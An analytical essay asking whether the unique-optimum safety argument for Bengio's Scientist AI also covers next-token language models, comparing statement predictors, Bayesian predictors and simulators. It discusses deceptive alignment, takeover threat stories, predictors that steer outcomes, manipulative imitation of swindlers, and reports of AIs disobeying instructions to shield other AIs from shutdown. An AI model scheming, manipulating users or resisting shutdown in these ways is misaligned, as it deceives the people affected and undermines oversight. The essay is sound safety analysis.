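# Does the Unique-Optimum Argument for Scientist AI Also Clear Next-Token Predictors?

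## The unique-optimum argument and the two kinds of predictor

Scientist AI is a design for an AI that answers questions about the world without pursuing goals in it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is developing it with colleagues at the nonprofit LawZero. Its central component is a predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability that a given statement is true. Its designers expect the predictor to be safe partly because its training has exactly one best solution. If only one set of answers is correct, a hidden aim cannot influence the answers of a fully trained predictor.

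Ordinary language models start from a training objective that also has a single best solution. They are first trained to predict the next word of human text, and the best solution is the probabilities with which people actually write one word after another. Yet the designers of Scientist AI regard a network trained this way as dangerous, because the people who wrote the text had goals of their own and sometimes lied. It is not obvious why having a single best solution would make Scientist AI safe but not a next-word predictor.

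### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The quick brown fox", an example from *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a good model puts most of the probability on "jumps". Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next and computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A model that gave "jumps" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of about 0.22. One that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and one that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has a loss of 10.37. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to lower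 the loss, and repeats this over an enormous body of text.

A model lowers its loss by matching the frequencies in its training text. Suppose a phrase occurs 100 times in that text, 70 times before one word and 30 times before another. The loss on that phrase is lowest only when the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) states the general result that, for a model flexible enough to represent any function of its input, the best solution is the record of how often each token follows each string in the training data. With unlimited text of the same kind, those frequencies would settle on the true distribution of text, meaning the rates at which the people behind the text write each continuation. A lemma in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) implies that any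 loss above the minimum then measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

The model outputs only probabilities. To produce text, a program draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it to the string, feeds the longer string back into the model and repeats. This process, called sampling, is needed to turn the probabilities into a letter or a plan. Developers of commercial chatbots also train the model further, often by rewarding answers that people like, which changes the objective altogether. Below, "next-token predictor" means the model without sampling or this further training.

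### Priors, likelihoods and posteriors

The Scientist AI predictor has a different target, which is defined in Bayesian terms. A prior assigns weights to hypotheses before any data come in. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data observed. Multiplying the two for every hypothesis and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior, which is how much weight each hypothesis deserves in light of the data. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) favour a prior that halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable.

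Suppose the longer theory nonetheless makes the observed data 4,096 times as probable as the shorter one does. The posterior then favours it by four to one, or 0.8 against 0.2. Suppose also that some action has a 0.1 chance of causing harm under the longer theory and a 0.9 chance under the shorter one. A Bayesian predictor averages these chances by weight and gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. A method that keeps only the best-fitting theory gives 0.1. This gap is a large part of why Bengio and colleagues are drawn to Bayesian methods, since a predictor that commits to one explanation can be confidently wrong about a danger that another plausible explanation predicts.

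Nobody can do this calculation exactly over every possible theory of the world. The plan is to train a neural network to approximate the result, so that most of the computation happens during training and answering a question takes little time.

### A predictor of statements

In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the network's input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and its output is 0.05. A query can also ask for the probability of a statement given that other statements are true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the Predictor as a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a context and a statement. The Predictor keeps no memory from one query to the next. "Yoshua uttered 'Hello!'" is a valid input, but "Hello!" alone is not, because it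 asserts nothing that could be true or false.

A language model also assigns probabilities to sentences, and these are easy to confuse with a statement predictor's. A statement predictor estimates how likely an event is, whereas a language model estimates how likely a particular description of it is. The probability that a text continues with the exact words "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" is tiny whatever the weather will be, because a writer could have put millions of other things there. A next-token predictor will also generally give "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" different probabilities, because people don't write them equally often. A statement predictor should give both the same probability.

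The training data also differ. In the Scientist AI design, a preparatory step called contextualization rewrites most text as records of who said what, so "the Earth is flat" enters the dataset as the fact that somebody said so. Whether the Earth is flat is a latent truth, an unobserved variable whose probability the predictor must estimate from the rest of the data.

### The argument, premise by premise

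In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues make the safety argument twice, first when they define the Scientist AI design and again when they discuss how unwanted agency might arise in it. The version below combines the two passages.

1. For every consistent query there is exactly one correct probability, which the prior and the data fix between them.
2. The training objective reaches its best value only when the predictor gives that probability for every query.
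3. A predictor at that optimum therefore has no set of equally good answers to choose from.
4. A hidden goal could influence the world through the predictor's answers only if there were such a choice, since the goal would have to tip the predictor towards one acceptable answer over another.
5. So a fully trained predictor cannot pursue hidden goals through its answers.

Ties matter so much to the argument because of the fourth premise. Suppose two answers to a question were equally correct, and one of them would lead its readers to act in a way that suited some process inside the network. Training would never penalise the network for favouring that answer, because both score the same. If only one answer is correct, favouring any other increases the error, and training penalises it.

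Bengio and colleagues themselves point out an exception. A conditional probability is a ratio: the probability that the condition and the statement are both true, divided by the probability of the condition. If the condition is impossible, the ratio is zero over zero and every answer fits equally well. For example, the training objective does not determine how likely rain is in Montreal given that Montreal both is and is not in Canada. They propose keeping inconsistent questions away from the predictor.

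Forecasts that change what they forecast cause a different difficulty. A published prediction that a bank will probably fail may start a run that makes it fail, while a published prediction that the bank is sound may keep it afloat, so either prediction could prove correct. In the 2026 version of the design, the predictor instead estimates how likely failure is if the system releases a particular number, and this estimate has a single right answer for each number. If several numbers would prove accurate once released, one must still be chosen, but the choice is made outside the network by the scaffold, the ordinary code around the predictor, using rules that people can inspect.

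The argument also describes an ideal. Real training stops early and real networks are finite, and Bengio and colleagues accept that their predictor will only approximate the optimum. They still see a benefit in a fixed target, because more computing power should then bring the predictor closer to the right answers. In current systems, by contrast, they see a tendency towards deception that grows with computing power.

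### The 2026 version

The later paper turns the second premise into a formal condition, Requirement 3.34. Write Q for a predictor, Pₙ for the posterior after n observations, and J for the training loss. The requirement is that

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q other than Pₙ.

The loss is zero if and only if the predictor agrees with the posterior on every query in the set it has to answer. This condition specifies what a training method must achieve, but the paper does not provide a finished method that achieves it. In 2025 the researchers had suggested using existing techniques, including generative flow networks, which learn to produce candidates in proportion to a given score.

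The posterior is "correct" only relative to its prior and data. It can be mistaken if either is poor, and a different prior gives a different unique optimum. Bengio and colleagues (2026) claim that the posterior is honest in the sense that it has no policy for reporting anything other than its own probabilities, and no stake in what happens after someone reads them.

They also say that a good target "alone is not enough to prevent implicit agency in practice". Two predictors can be equally far from the posterior but wrong in very different ways, and one of them might have a harmful pattern of errors. The 2026 paper therefore adds a second condition, consequence invariance, which forbids the training process from favouring a predictor because of the effects of its answers. It also adds a theorem about predictors that have not yet reached the optimum. Uniqueness is now one part of a larger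 safety case, though still the part that describes what a perfectly trained predictor would be like.

### What "no hidden goals" can mean

Premises 1 to 4 don't require the target to be the truth. The argument works just as well, at least for an ideally trained model, if "the probability that the statement is true" is replaced with "the probability that this token comes next in human text". Each stretch of text has one correct distribution over the next token. The loss is lowest only at that distribution, so a model with a hidden goal has no equally good predictions to choose between.

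Bengio and colleagues accept much of this. They describe agency as resting on three pillars: affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. Uniqueness limits affordances, since a predictor with one permissible answer has almost no choice of what to do. On goal-directedness, they say that neither the pretrained language model nor the Scientist AI acts to push the world towards a preferred state. The difference, in their view, is that a language model models human language and the Scientist AI models the world.

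The same paper also warns against learning by imitation. People are agents, so a model that continues their text imitates agents. A prompt can lead the model to imitate a particular type of person, sometimes an unkind one, and the model may infer what that person wants and write text that helps achieve it. Some of the people it imitates would, in an AI's position, want to preserve themselves or deceive their users.

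These two positions are compatible, but only because "hidden goals" can mean two different things.

The first is steering, in which a predictor gives its answers because of the effects they will have. A weather forecaster who overstates the chance of rain to keep people at home is steering.

The second is agent simulation, where the output expresses somebody's goals whether or not the predictor has any. Suppose an accountant who has stolen from a firm is writing to the auditor, and the text breaks off at "As for the missing money,". Accurate next-token probabilities will favour a denial, so sampling from them will usually produce a lie, possibly a persuasive one. The auditor who reads it is deceived even though the model's probabilities match how such letters tend to continue.

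In the same case, a statement predictor might assign a probability of 0.9 to the accountant having taken the money and 0.95 to the accountant denying it. The second answer is not a lie, even if the denial would be, because it only estimates how likely the denial is.

In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues come close to drawing this distinction. They write that a model of human text is not goal-directed "as a predictive model", and add in a footnote that sampling from it often produces agentic behaviour through imitation. The 2026 paper uses a broader term, implicit agency, for goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. It traces this behaviour both to imitating people in pretraining and to later training that rewards outputs for their effects. The term therefore covers both agent simulation, which is the first source,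 and steering, which the second source leads to.

By itself, the unique-optimum argument addresses steering but not agent simulation. If a question has a single correct answer, the predictor has no room to shade it, but that answer may still express a person's goals, depending on the question. Most of the disagreement over whether the argument also covers language models comes from some people meaning steering and others agent simulation when they call a predictor safe.

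### Three predictors and three views

An ordinary next-token predictor fits frequencies and predicts words, whereas the statement predictor averages over hypotheses and evaluates claims. Comparing only these two systems cannot show which difference matters. A useful intermediate case is the Bayesian next-token predictor, an ideal system that weights every hypothesis about how text comes about by its prior and its fit to the data, then averages the hypotheses' predictions of the next token.

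| | What it gives a probability for | How it arrives at the number | Its one best solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token predictor | The next token | Fits one network to the text | The true distribution of text |
| Bayesian next-token predictor | The next token | Averages over hypotheses about how text comes about | The posterior probability of each next token |
| Statement predictor | Whether a statement is true | Averages over hypotheses about the world | The posterior probability of each statement |

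The first two predictors differ only in that the Bayesian one averages over hypotheses. Where the training text is plentiful, they give nearly the same answers because the data outweigh the prior. They can differ on unusual strings. If a string never occurs in the training text, the training loss alone does not determine what should follow it, so two networks with equally low loss can disagree. The Bayesian predictor still gives a definite answer, provided its hypotheses give the string some probability. On a finite body of text, averaging therefore makes the optimum unique in places where plain next-token training does not. But it does not stop the predictor from continuing the accountant's letter with a lie, because accurate hypotheses about embezzlers help it predict the denial.

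The Bayesian next-token predictor and the statement predictor both use Bayesian averaging, but the first predicts what somebody would write and the second predicts what is true. If the Bayesian method makes Scientist AI safe, the Bayesian next-token predictor should be safe too. If that predictor is as dangerous as an ordinary language model, Scientist AI's safety has to come from predicting what is true.

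That leaves three views of the argument. The first holds that it clears both next-token predictors and the statement predictor, since neither has any freedom to steer at its optimum. On this view, the danger in language models comes from how people sample from them and train them afterwards. The second holds that the argument clears only the statement predictor, because a unique answer is safe only when it is about whether a claim is true, not what a person with goals would say. The third holds that it clears neither, because we can infer too little from the existence of one perfect solution about the imperfect network that training produces, or about what people will build around it.

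## The case that the argument clears next-token predictors too

The unique-optimum argument works for any training loss with exactly one best set of answers, and the ordinary language-model loss has one. A short calculation proves this and also shows how much a predictor's loss rises if it skews its answers towards a goal.

### One minimum, and the cost of leaving it

Take one context, meaning a string of tokens for the model to continue. Let p(w) be the true probability that people continue it with the token w, and q(w) the probability that the model gives. Each time the context occurs, the loss is −ln q(w) for whichever token came next. Over many occurrences the average loss is

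L(q) = −Σ p(w) ln q(w),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding and subtracting the same quantity, Σ p(w) ln p(w), splits the loss in two:

L(q) = −Σ p(w) ln p(w) + Σ p(w) ln [p(w) / q(w)].

The sum before the plus sign is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable people's writing is at that point. The model's probabilities don't appear in it, so training can't reduce it. The sum after the plus sign is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from wrong probabilities.

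The divergence is zero when the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise, because ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only when x = 1. Substituting q(w)/p(w) for x and averaging over the tokens people use turns the left side into minus the divergence and the right side into at most 1 − 1 = 0.

Suppose people follow a phrase with one word 70% of the time and with another 30% of the time. A model that assigns these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.611 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This is the entropy, the lowest average loss any model can achieve. A model that assigns 0.5 to each word has an average loss of 0.693 nats, and the difference of 0.082 is the divergence.

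Suppose that some process inside the network would benefit if the second word came up more often, and it shifts the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The loss rises by 0.022 nats. A shift the other way, to 0.8 and 0.2, raises it by 0.028. Training pushes the probabilities back in both cases, whatever the reason for the shift. But a small shift, to 0.69 and 0.31, raises the loss by only about 0.0002 nats. This matters because real networks never quite reach the minimum.

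Over a whole body of text, the expected loss is the average of L(q) across contexts, weighted by how often each one occurs. This loss minus the entropy is zero for the true distribution and positive for any predictor that departs from it in a context that occurs. Bengio and colleagues require the same of their own training objective in Requirement 3.34, with the posterior as the target. The language model has some advantage here, because developers already minimise its loss routinely, while the statement predictor still lacks a finished training method.

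The argument needs a loss with a single minimum, and the observations alone must determine where that minimum lies. Suppose a programmer counts the loss double whenever the first of the two words comes next. The new loss still has exactly one minimum, but it lies at 0.82 and 0.18, so a perfectly trained predictor would overstate the first word's probability. Plain log loss meets this second condition because it counts every occurrence of every token equally.

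### What Bengio and colleagues concede

Bengio and colleagues also used double weighting as an example in 2025 to explain what a goal is. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained with ordinary log loss has no such preference, but giving one class double weight in the loss introduces one.

They then apply this test to language models. They write that a model of the distribution of human text "is not goal-directed", and they liken the Scientist AI to it in this respect. Developers usually add goal-directedness through further training. Even without that training, a scaffold can use the model in a goal-directed way by putting a goal in each prompt.

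This concession matters more because Bengio and colleagues also hold, in the same discussion, that an AI needs affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence together to be dangerous in the ways they describe, so removing any one of them would deal with most of the risk of losing control. By that standard, a next-token predictor that lacks goal-directedness already avoids most of that risk. They don't draw this conclusion, and they warn elsewhere in the paper about imitating people. But if they are right about goal-directedness, the advantage of a statement predictor has to come from something other than its lack of goals.

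### Where more than one answer is possible

The calculation above covers only contexts that occur, so the loss does not determine the predictions for any other strings. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁵ possible strings of ten tokens, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens contains at most ten trillion of them. Most of the missing strings are gibberish, but many are sensible. The pseudonymous writer janus points out in the 2022 essay *Simulators* that the vast majority of prompts that elicit coherent text from a language model never occur as openings in its training data.

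In practice, a network uses the same parameters for familiar and unfamiliar strings, so what it learns from the familiar ones also shapes its answers to the unfamiliar ones. This usually works well, but because of how networks generalise, not because the uniqueness of the minimum guarantees it.

A Bayesian next-token predictor has no such gap. In the simplest case, only two words can follow a context, and the prior treats every frequency of the first word between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. If that word has come next k times out of n, Bayes' rule gives it a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). For 70 times out of 100, this is 71/102, or about 0.696, close to the 0.7 that ordinary training would reach. For a context that has never occurred, ordinary training would leave the probability undetermined, while Bayes' rule gives exactly 1/2, which may be a poor estimate but is the only one consistent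 with the prior.

The statement predictor's answer is undetermined when the condition contradicts itself. This problem affects slightly more cases than the Montreal example suggests. Bengio and colleagues note in 2026 that the posterior gives a unique answer when the condition is possible together with the training data, which is a stricter test than whether the condition is consistent with itself. This limits a safety technique they recommended a year earlier, in which users ask about a hypothetical world where the AI's output has no influence. If the data rule out that world, the question has no determinate answer.

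Conditions that are merely very improbable cause a practical problem. Suppose a condition has probability 0.0001, and the probability that both it and the statement are true is 0.00005. The correct probability of the statement given the condition is 0.5, but an error of only 0.00002 in the second figure would change it to 0.3 or 0.7. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest refusing questions whose premise falls below some small probability, particularly where a wrong answer could do harm.

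People can write contradictions, so a Bayesian next-token predictor with a broad prior has exactly one correct set of probabilities for what follows even a text like "Montreal is in Canada and Montreal is not in Canada, so". If uniqueness were all that mattered, the argument for safety would therefore be slightly stronger for this predictor than for the statement predictor.

### Predictions that change the outcome

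Self-fulfilling forecasts also allow more than one accurate answer. Let f(q) be the real chance that a bank fails after a forecaster publishes the probability q. The forecast is accurate if f(q) = q. Suppose that customers stay calm when the published figure is below 0.3, and the bank then has a 0.05 chance of failing. At 0.3 or above, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance is 0.9. Both 0.05 and 0.9 are accurate forecasts, so a forecaster who wanted the bank to fail could publish 0.9 and still be accurate.

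Sometimes no forecast is accurate. Suppose a dam has a 0.8 chance of bursting if the published forecast is below 0.5. If the forecast is 0.5 or above, engineers repair the dam and cut the chance to 0.1. Every forecast is then wrong, and the closest is just under 0.5, about 0.3 too low. In such cases, the 2026 design's scaffold can search for the forecast with the smallest error.

Next-token pretraining avoids the difficulty more simply. The corpus already exists when training begins, so no prediction can alter the token that comes next in it. The model has to be right about how people continued sentences about banks, not about the bank itself, and those sentences are in the corpus whatever the model predicts. A self-fulfilling choice could arise if developers scored a model on text that people wrote after its release, because the model's own output might have influenced that text. If they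 use the newer text only to train a successor, the successor's corpus is also fixed. Bengio and colleagues likewise allow later observations into a larger dataset for a new training run, but never into the current run.

In *Simulators*, janus uses this to argue against describing a language model as an agent that wants to predict text well. Such an agent would have reasons to make text easier to predict, to improve itself and to avoid being switched off. Bengio and colleagues have a similar worry about any question-answering AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions, since making the world more predictable would help it do so. But during pretraining, nobody samples text from the model and evaluates the effects of that text, so training doesn't reward the model for influencing what it will later have to predict.

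### Is pretraining consequence-invariant?

Consequence invariance has an informal and a formal version. The informal version is a rule against favouring a predictor for the effects of its answers. It applies to the loss, the updates and the choice of which saved copy of the network to keep.

Pretraining on a fixed corpus can satisfy all of this. The loss compares the model's probabilities with tokens in an archive, and developers can choose between saved copies by testing them on archived text held back from training. They would break the rule if they released two copies and kept the one whose users were happier. The later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot breaks the rule by design, since it rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. Many of the people who wrote the corpus wanted to influence their readers, and their aims shape the data, but the loss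 does not reward the model for advancing those aims after release.

The formal version relies on symmetry. If possible futures are exchanged for one another in a way that leaves the past and every prior probability unchanged, a consequence-invariant loss gives a predictor the same score before and after the exchange. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of an upward step is whatever the predictor publishes, as long as that lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so any forecast in this range is accurate once published, and accuracy alone leaves the predictor free to choose among them. Invariance removes some of that freedom. Swapping up and down gives a mirror image of every future, so an invariant predictor that favours an upward step at −3 must favour a downward step by the same amount at +3. It therefore cannot drive the number to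 +5 from both sides. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still drive the number to 0, which is its own mirror image.

The next-token loss on an existing archive passes the formal test. It scores only predictions about the past, which the exchange doesn't change, so the score stays the same. Bengio and colleagues think some non-Bayesian methods probably produce invariant predictors, although they don't mention language models at that point.

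The formal version also applies to each update of the network, where it is much harder to satisfy. An update that improves predictions about old text also changes the answers to other questions, and nobody can guarantee that it changes them symmetrically. A statement predictor would have the same problem because it would also be a neural network.

### Would a good imitator take over?

The case so far rests on how training works, but another argument starts from the people the model imitates. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced AI trained to imitate humans would very probably not take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. Michael Cohen also co-authored both Scientist AI papers, so he has argued that imitation is probably safe and also helped propose an alternative to it.

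The main argument is that an AI that gained total control over humanity and accepted human extinction would be easy to tell apart from a person, and so would be a terrible imitation. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they had. Since training pushes the AI towards being indistinguishable from people, Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts disaster should have to make every step of the story plausible. They examine six such stories, though some of the people who proposed them regard them only as possibilities.

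Three of the stories involve a goal-seeking process inside the imitator. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about. The part of the system making these decisions would aim for accuracy, and might seize the world's resources to achieve it. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a process needs beliefs about what its choices affect. Throughout its history, its choices have affected only the computation it is part of. A model in which they also affect the Earth is more complicated and explains nothing extra, so the process has no reason to adopt it. The process could know a lot about the Earth without modeling itself as able to change it.

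Yudkowsky's 2023 version starts from the fact that a system able to imitate human planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that human planning is rather lazy and doesn't involve taking over the world to ensure success. They add that computing a plan is different from carrying it out, since a routine can work out which emails would get a factory to make computers without sending any of them.

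The third is deceptive alignment, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from 2019 work by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A process with its own goal imitates people well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its goal after release. Cohen and Hutter point out that some part of the network must still predict what a person would do. During training, the scheming part only approves that prediction, so a component that always approved would do just as well. Further training should therefore repurpose the scheming part for something more useful. They concede that this reply is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

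In two more stories, the model learns a wrong explanation of the data. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the first instead. The reply is that a single model has to fit all the data, and people's most careful work still looks nothing like conquering the world to guarantee a result.

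Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a stranger possibility in 2016. A predictor with a very broad prior might give significant weight to the hypothesis that its data come from intelligent beings outside our world who reproduced the human record by luck and plan to insert a harmful error at a crucial moment. Cohen and Hutter note that these beings would have to choose our world from some range of worlds worth influencing. A hypothesis that draws a world directly from that range, without the beings, is simpler and fits the data equally well. Christiano's objection matters because it would apply even to a predictor that computed its posterior exactly. It would also apply to statement predictors, for which Bengio and colleagues give a related answer: a hidden agenda makes a theory longer, which lowers its prior probability, and probably makes its predictions worse.

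The remaining story comes from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who in 2022 imagined a model that treats its own recent output as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues it. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless someone deliberately sets it up. Even then, the model would be imitating a human author, and no human author knows a workable plan for conquering the world.

That last reply depends on imitation staying within human ability, which is the weakest part of the case. Suppose a text gives the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to multiply the primes, which is easy. A predictor reads the product first, so it has to factor that number to give the right primes their true probability, which is close to one. The exact optimum for next-token prediction is therefore well beyond human ability in some contexts. Bengio and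 colleagues, Cohen among them, also warn that imitation could lead to superhuman capabilities, because a model learns from almost everyone's writing and can run as many fast copies. The historical record also contains no one with total power over humanity, so it offers little evidence of what a person in that position would do.

These points weaken the argument but don't refute it, because a system can be capable of something and not do it. Even if the argument holds, its conclusion is narrow. People commit fraud, so an imitator that commits fraud can still be imitating them accurately.

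Cohen and Hutter also say that their argument does not extend to AI trained by reinforcement learning to plan over the long term. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio co-authored, penalising such an agent for its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a trusted predictor does not reliably constrain it when the predictor is Bayesian. So even if a next-token predictor is safe, an agent built from it may not be, even when developers penalise the agent for departing from the predictor.

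### The predictor and its characters

Language models produce text full of goals, and any defence of them has to account for this. In *Simulators*, janus does so by separating the simulator, which is the trained model, from the simulacra, which are the characters and events in the text it generates. janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern how a person behaves and how a rock falls but don't have the person's goals.

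The same network can write two characters with opposite aims in a single scene. It will also write a villain's plan that fails through arrogance, because stories often go that way, which would be strange if the network shared the villain's goals. From such cases janus draws the "prediction orthogonality thesis", that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective, pursuing it well or badly, up to the limit of the model's own ability. Getting better at predicting a schemer does not by itself make the model a schemer. Some tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, don't reflect the pursuit of any goal.

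One possible objection is that the network is still an agent, an actor who wants to play every part convincingly. janus compares this to describing physics as an agent that wants the universe to evolve correctly. The objection adds a hidden actor for whom there is no evidence.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, develop the same idea with a game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks questions about the object. At the end, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates the final reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it cannot have settled on one at the start. They suggest that a language model likewise maintains a range of characters consistent with the conversation so far, and narrows the range as the conversation continues.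 When a user provokes a chatbot into making threats, this shows that its training text contains threatening people, not that the model had an agenda all along. They write that the simulator has "no agency of its own, not even in a degraded sense".

The game shows only that the chatbot had no fixed object in mind, and a system could lack a fixed object and still have a fixed preference. Shanahan and colleagues also note that the result would change if the chatbot first wrote its choice in a hidden note. But they count the program that samples text as part of the simulator, so their claim covers more than the bare predictor that the unique-optimum argument is about.

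One reply to this view is that predicting agents well may require something like an agent inside the network. To predict a chess master's next move, a network has to find good moves, and a process that searches for moves leading to a win has a kind of aim. This makes no difference to the answers at the optimum, because only one set of probabilities is correct however the network computes it. But it could matter a great deal in a network that falls short of the optimum.

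Bengio and colleagues can't easily dismiss the distinction between a predictor and its characters, because their 2026 design for Scientist AI relies on it. They distinguish predicting agents honestly from being an agent who makes predictions in order to influence events. Their predictor is supposed to forecast plans and lies without planning or lying. If a system that estimates truths can do this, any claim that a system that estimates words can't do the same needs an explanation.

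A more serious difficulty is that a predictor's characters can do harm even if the predictor itself has no goals. In *Simulators*, janus cites an earlier essay arguing that a model's outputs can be as deadly as an agent's even if the model doesn't care about their consequences. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once role-play affects the world, through a user or through tools such as email, the difference between a model acting for itself and playing a character that does "starts to look a little moot".

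Anyone who holds that the unique-optimum argument clears next-token predictors has to accept that the letter a program samples from the optimal predictor will usually still contain the thieving accountant's lie. The predictor is not aimed at making the auditor believe or doubt the accountant, and it cannot make the denial more or less likely.

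## The case that the training target makes the difference

LawZero's case begins with the accountant's lie. If a program can sample that lie from a perfectly trained predictor, then having only one best solution doesn't make the predictor safe. It only ensures that training pushes the predictor towards that solution. The true distribution of text includes the threats, scams and cover stories that people write, as often as they write them, so a predictor that has to match this distribution can't leave them out.

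On this view, Scientist AI is safer because its one solution is a set of estimates of what is true, and such estimates need not express anybody's goals.

### Learning from people who want things

Bengio and colleagues develop their warning about imitating people in section 2.5 of their 2025 paper. A long prompt can describe a very particular kind of person, who may not be benevolent.

That person has goals, and the prompt need not mention them. Suppose a series of affectionate messages to a lonely widower reads like the work of a romance fraudster, although none of them mentions money. A good predictor will still raise the probability that the next message mentions a sick relative and an unpaid hospital bill, because such messages often lead to a story like that. If a program samples the next message and sends it, the widower receives a request that serves a fraudster's purpose, even though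 no fraudster is involved.

Developers try to keep models from taking on harmful characters by steering them towards well-behaved ones, through prompts and further training. Bengio and colleagues doubt that this steering can give strong assurances, because users can often undo it with adversarial prompts and nobody can foresee every context in which a harmful character might appear.

### Manipulation without error

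To see how this happens at the exact optimum, suppose the training text contains 100,000 letters inviting people to invest in a fund, and swindlers wrote 10,000 of them. After an opening that all the letters share, the optimum gives manipulative continuations a total probability of 0.1, so a program that samples from it writes manipulation one time in ten.

Now suppose the prompt also contains the line "Please don't mention this to your family yet", which swindlers include in 8.1% of their letters and honest sellers in 0.1% of theirs. The line appears in 810 manipulative letters and 90 honest ones, so 90% of the letters containing it are manipulative, and the optimum writes manipulation nine times in ten. Bayes' rule gives the same result, because a swindler is 81 times as likely as an honest seller to include the line, and multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 81 gives 9 to 1.

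Subtler evidence can have the same effect, since ten independent clues, each only about 1.55 times as common in swindlers' letters, also give a combined factor of 81. A user could supply them over a long conversation without noticing. Sampling can strengthen the effect, because each manipulative sentence becomes part of the prompt for the next one and makes a swindler still more likely.

The predictor has made no error and no hidden choice, and training would penalise a safer one. Suppose a predictor gave manipulation a probability of 0.1 after the revealing line. If we treat the continuation as a single choice between manipulation and honesty, its average loss would be 1.76 nats above the minimum, and training would push that probability back towards 0.9. The same penalty that keeps a hidden goal of the network's own out of its predictions also preserves the swindlers' goals in those predictions.

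Developers could change the target by removing manipulative letters from the training text, but they would have to find nearly all of them. A filter that removed 90% would leave 1,000. At the same rate as before, 81 of these would contain the revealing line, as would 90 honest letters. The optimal predictor would still produce manipulation 47% of the time after that line.

### What calibration leaves out

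Averaging over hypotheses barely changes the result in this example. If every rate of manipulation is equally plausible at the start, a Bayesian next-token predictor reaches 0.899. Bengio and colleagues make the same point more generally, arguing that careful, calibrated inference does not stop an AI from being deceptive. The AI can be exactly right about how likely somebody is to say something without indicating whether the statement is true.

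This also answers the defence that a next-token predictor is harmless until somebody samples from it. Suppose an investor never samples, but adds "Has the fund ever lost money?" to the letter and looks up the probability that the answer is "No". Nearly every seller would say "No", so the probability is about 0.99. But if that answer is true for 5% of swindlers and 95% of honest sellers, the probability that the fund has never lost money is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14. Both figures are correct, but the investor needs the second rather than the next-token predictor's 0.99.

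A better prompt might help. For instance, the investor could present the question as part of an auditor's report and get the probability that an auditor would write a given answer. But the investor would then have to know which writers to trust, and that is much of what they wanted to find out.

Asking for honesty doesn't solve the problem either. Bengio and colleagues consider a prompt that says to make only true statements, but point out that people given this instruction still lie and make mistakes. In the letters, an assurance of honesty could even backfire. If swindlers offer one twice as often as honest sellers do, adding it to the prompt raises the share of manipulation from 90% to about 95%.

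Bengio draws a similar contrast in a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argues that the only thing anyone can ask an ordinary language model is whether a person would respond in a particular way. A prompt can change which person the model imitates, but "you get what a person would say", and people deceive for all kinds of reasons.

Wiblin is surprised that Bengio puts so much weight on pretraining when companies are working so hard to turn models into agents with explicit goals. Bengio replies that both worry him. He cites reports that AIs have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. He finds this hard to explain by training with rewards, because it isn't clear how an AI benefits from protecting another. Imitation explains it more easily, since people protect others like themselves. This is some evidence for imitation, but commercial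 models go through both kinds of training, so we can't tell from the behaviour alone which one produced it.

### Separating claims from facts

LawZero's remedy changes both the data and what the network has to estimate. The first step, contextualization, classifies every record as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the place and date. A record counts as a communication act by default.

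Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with the Flat Earth Society, which claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The dataset records only that the society made this claim in its FAQ in 2025. The predictor should give the claim itself a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data. Recording the source and date helps the predictor learn how far to trust each source.

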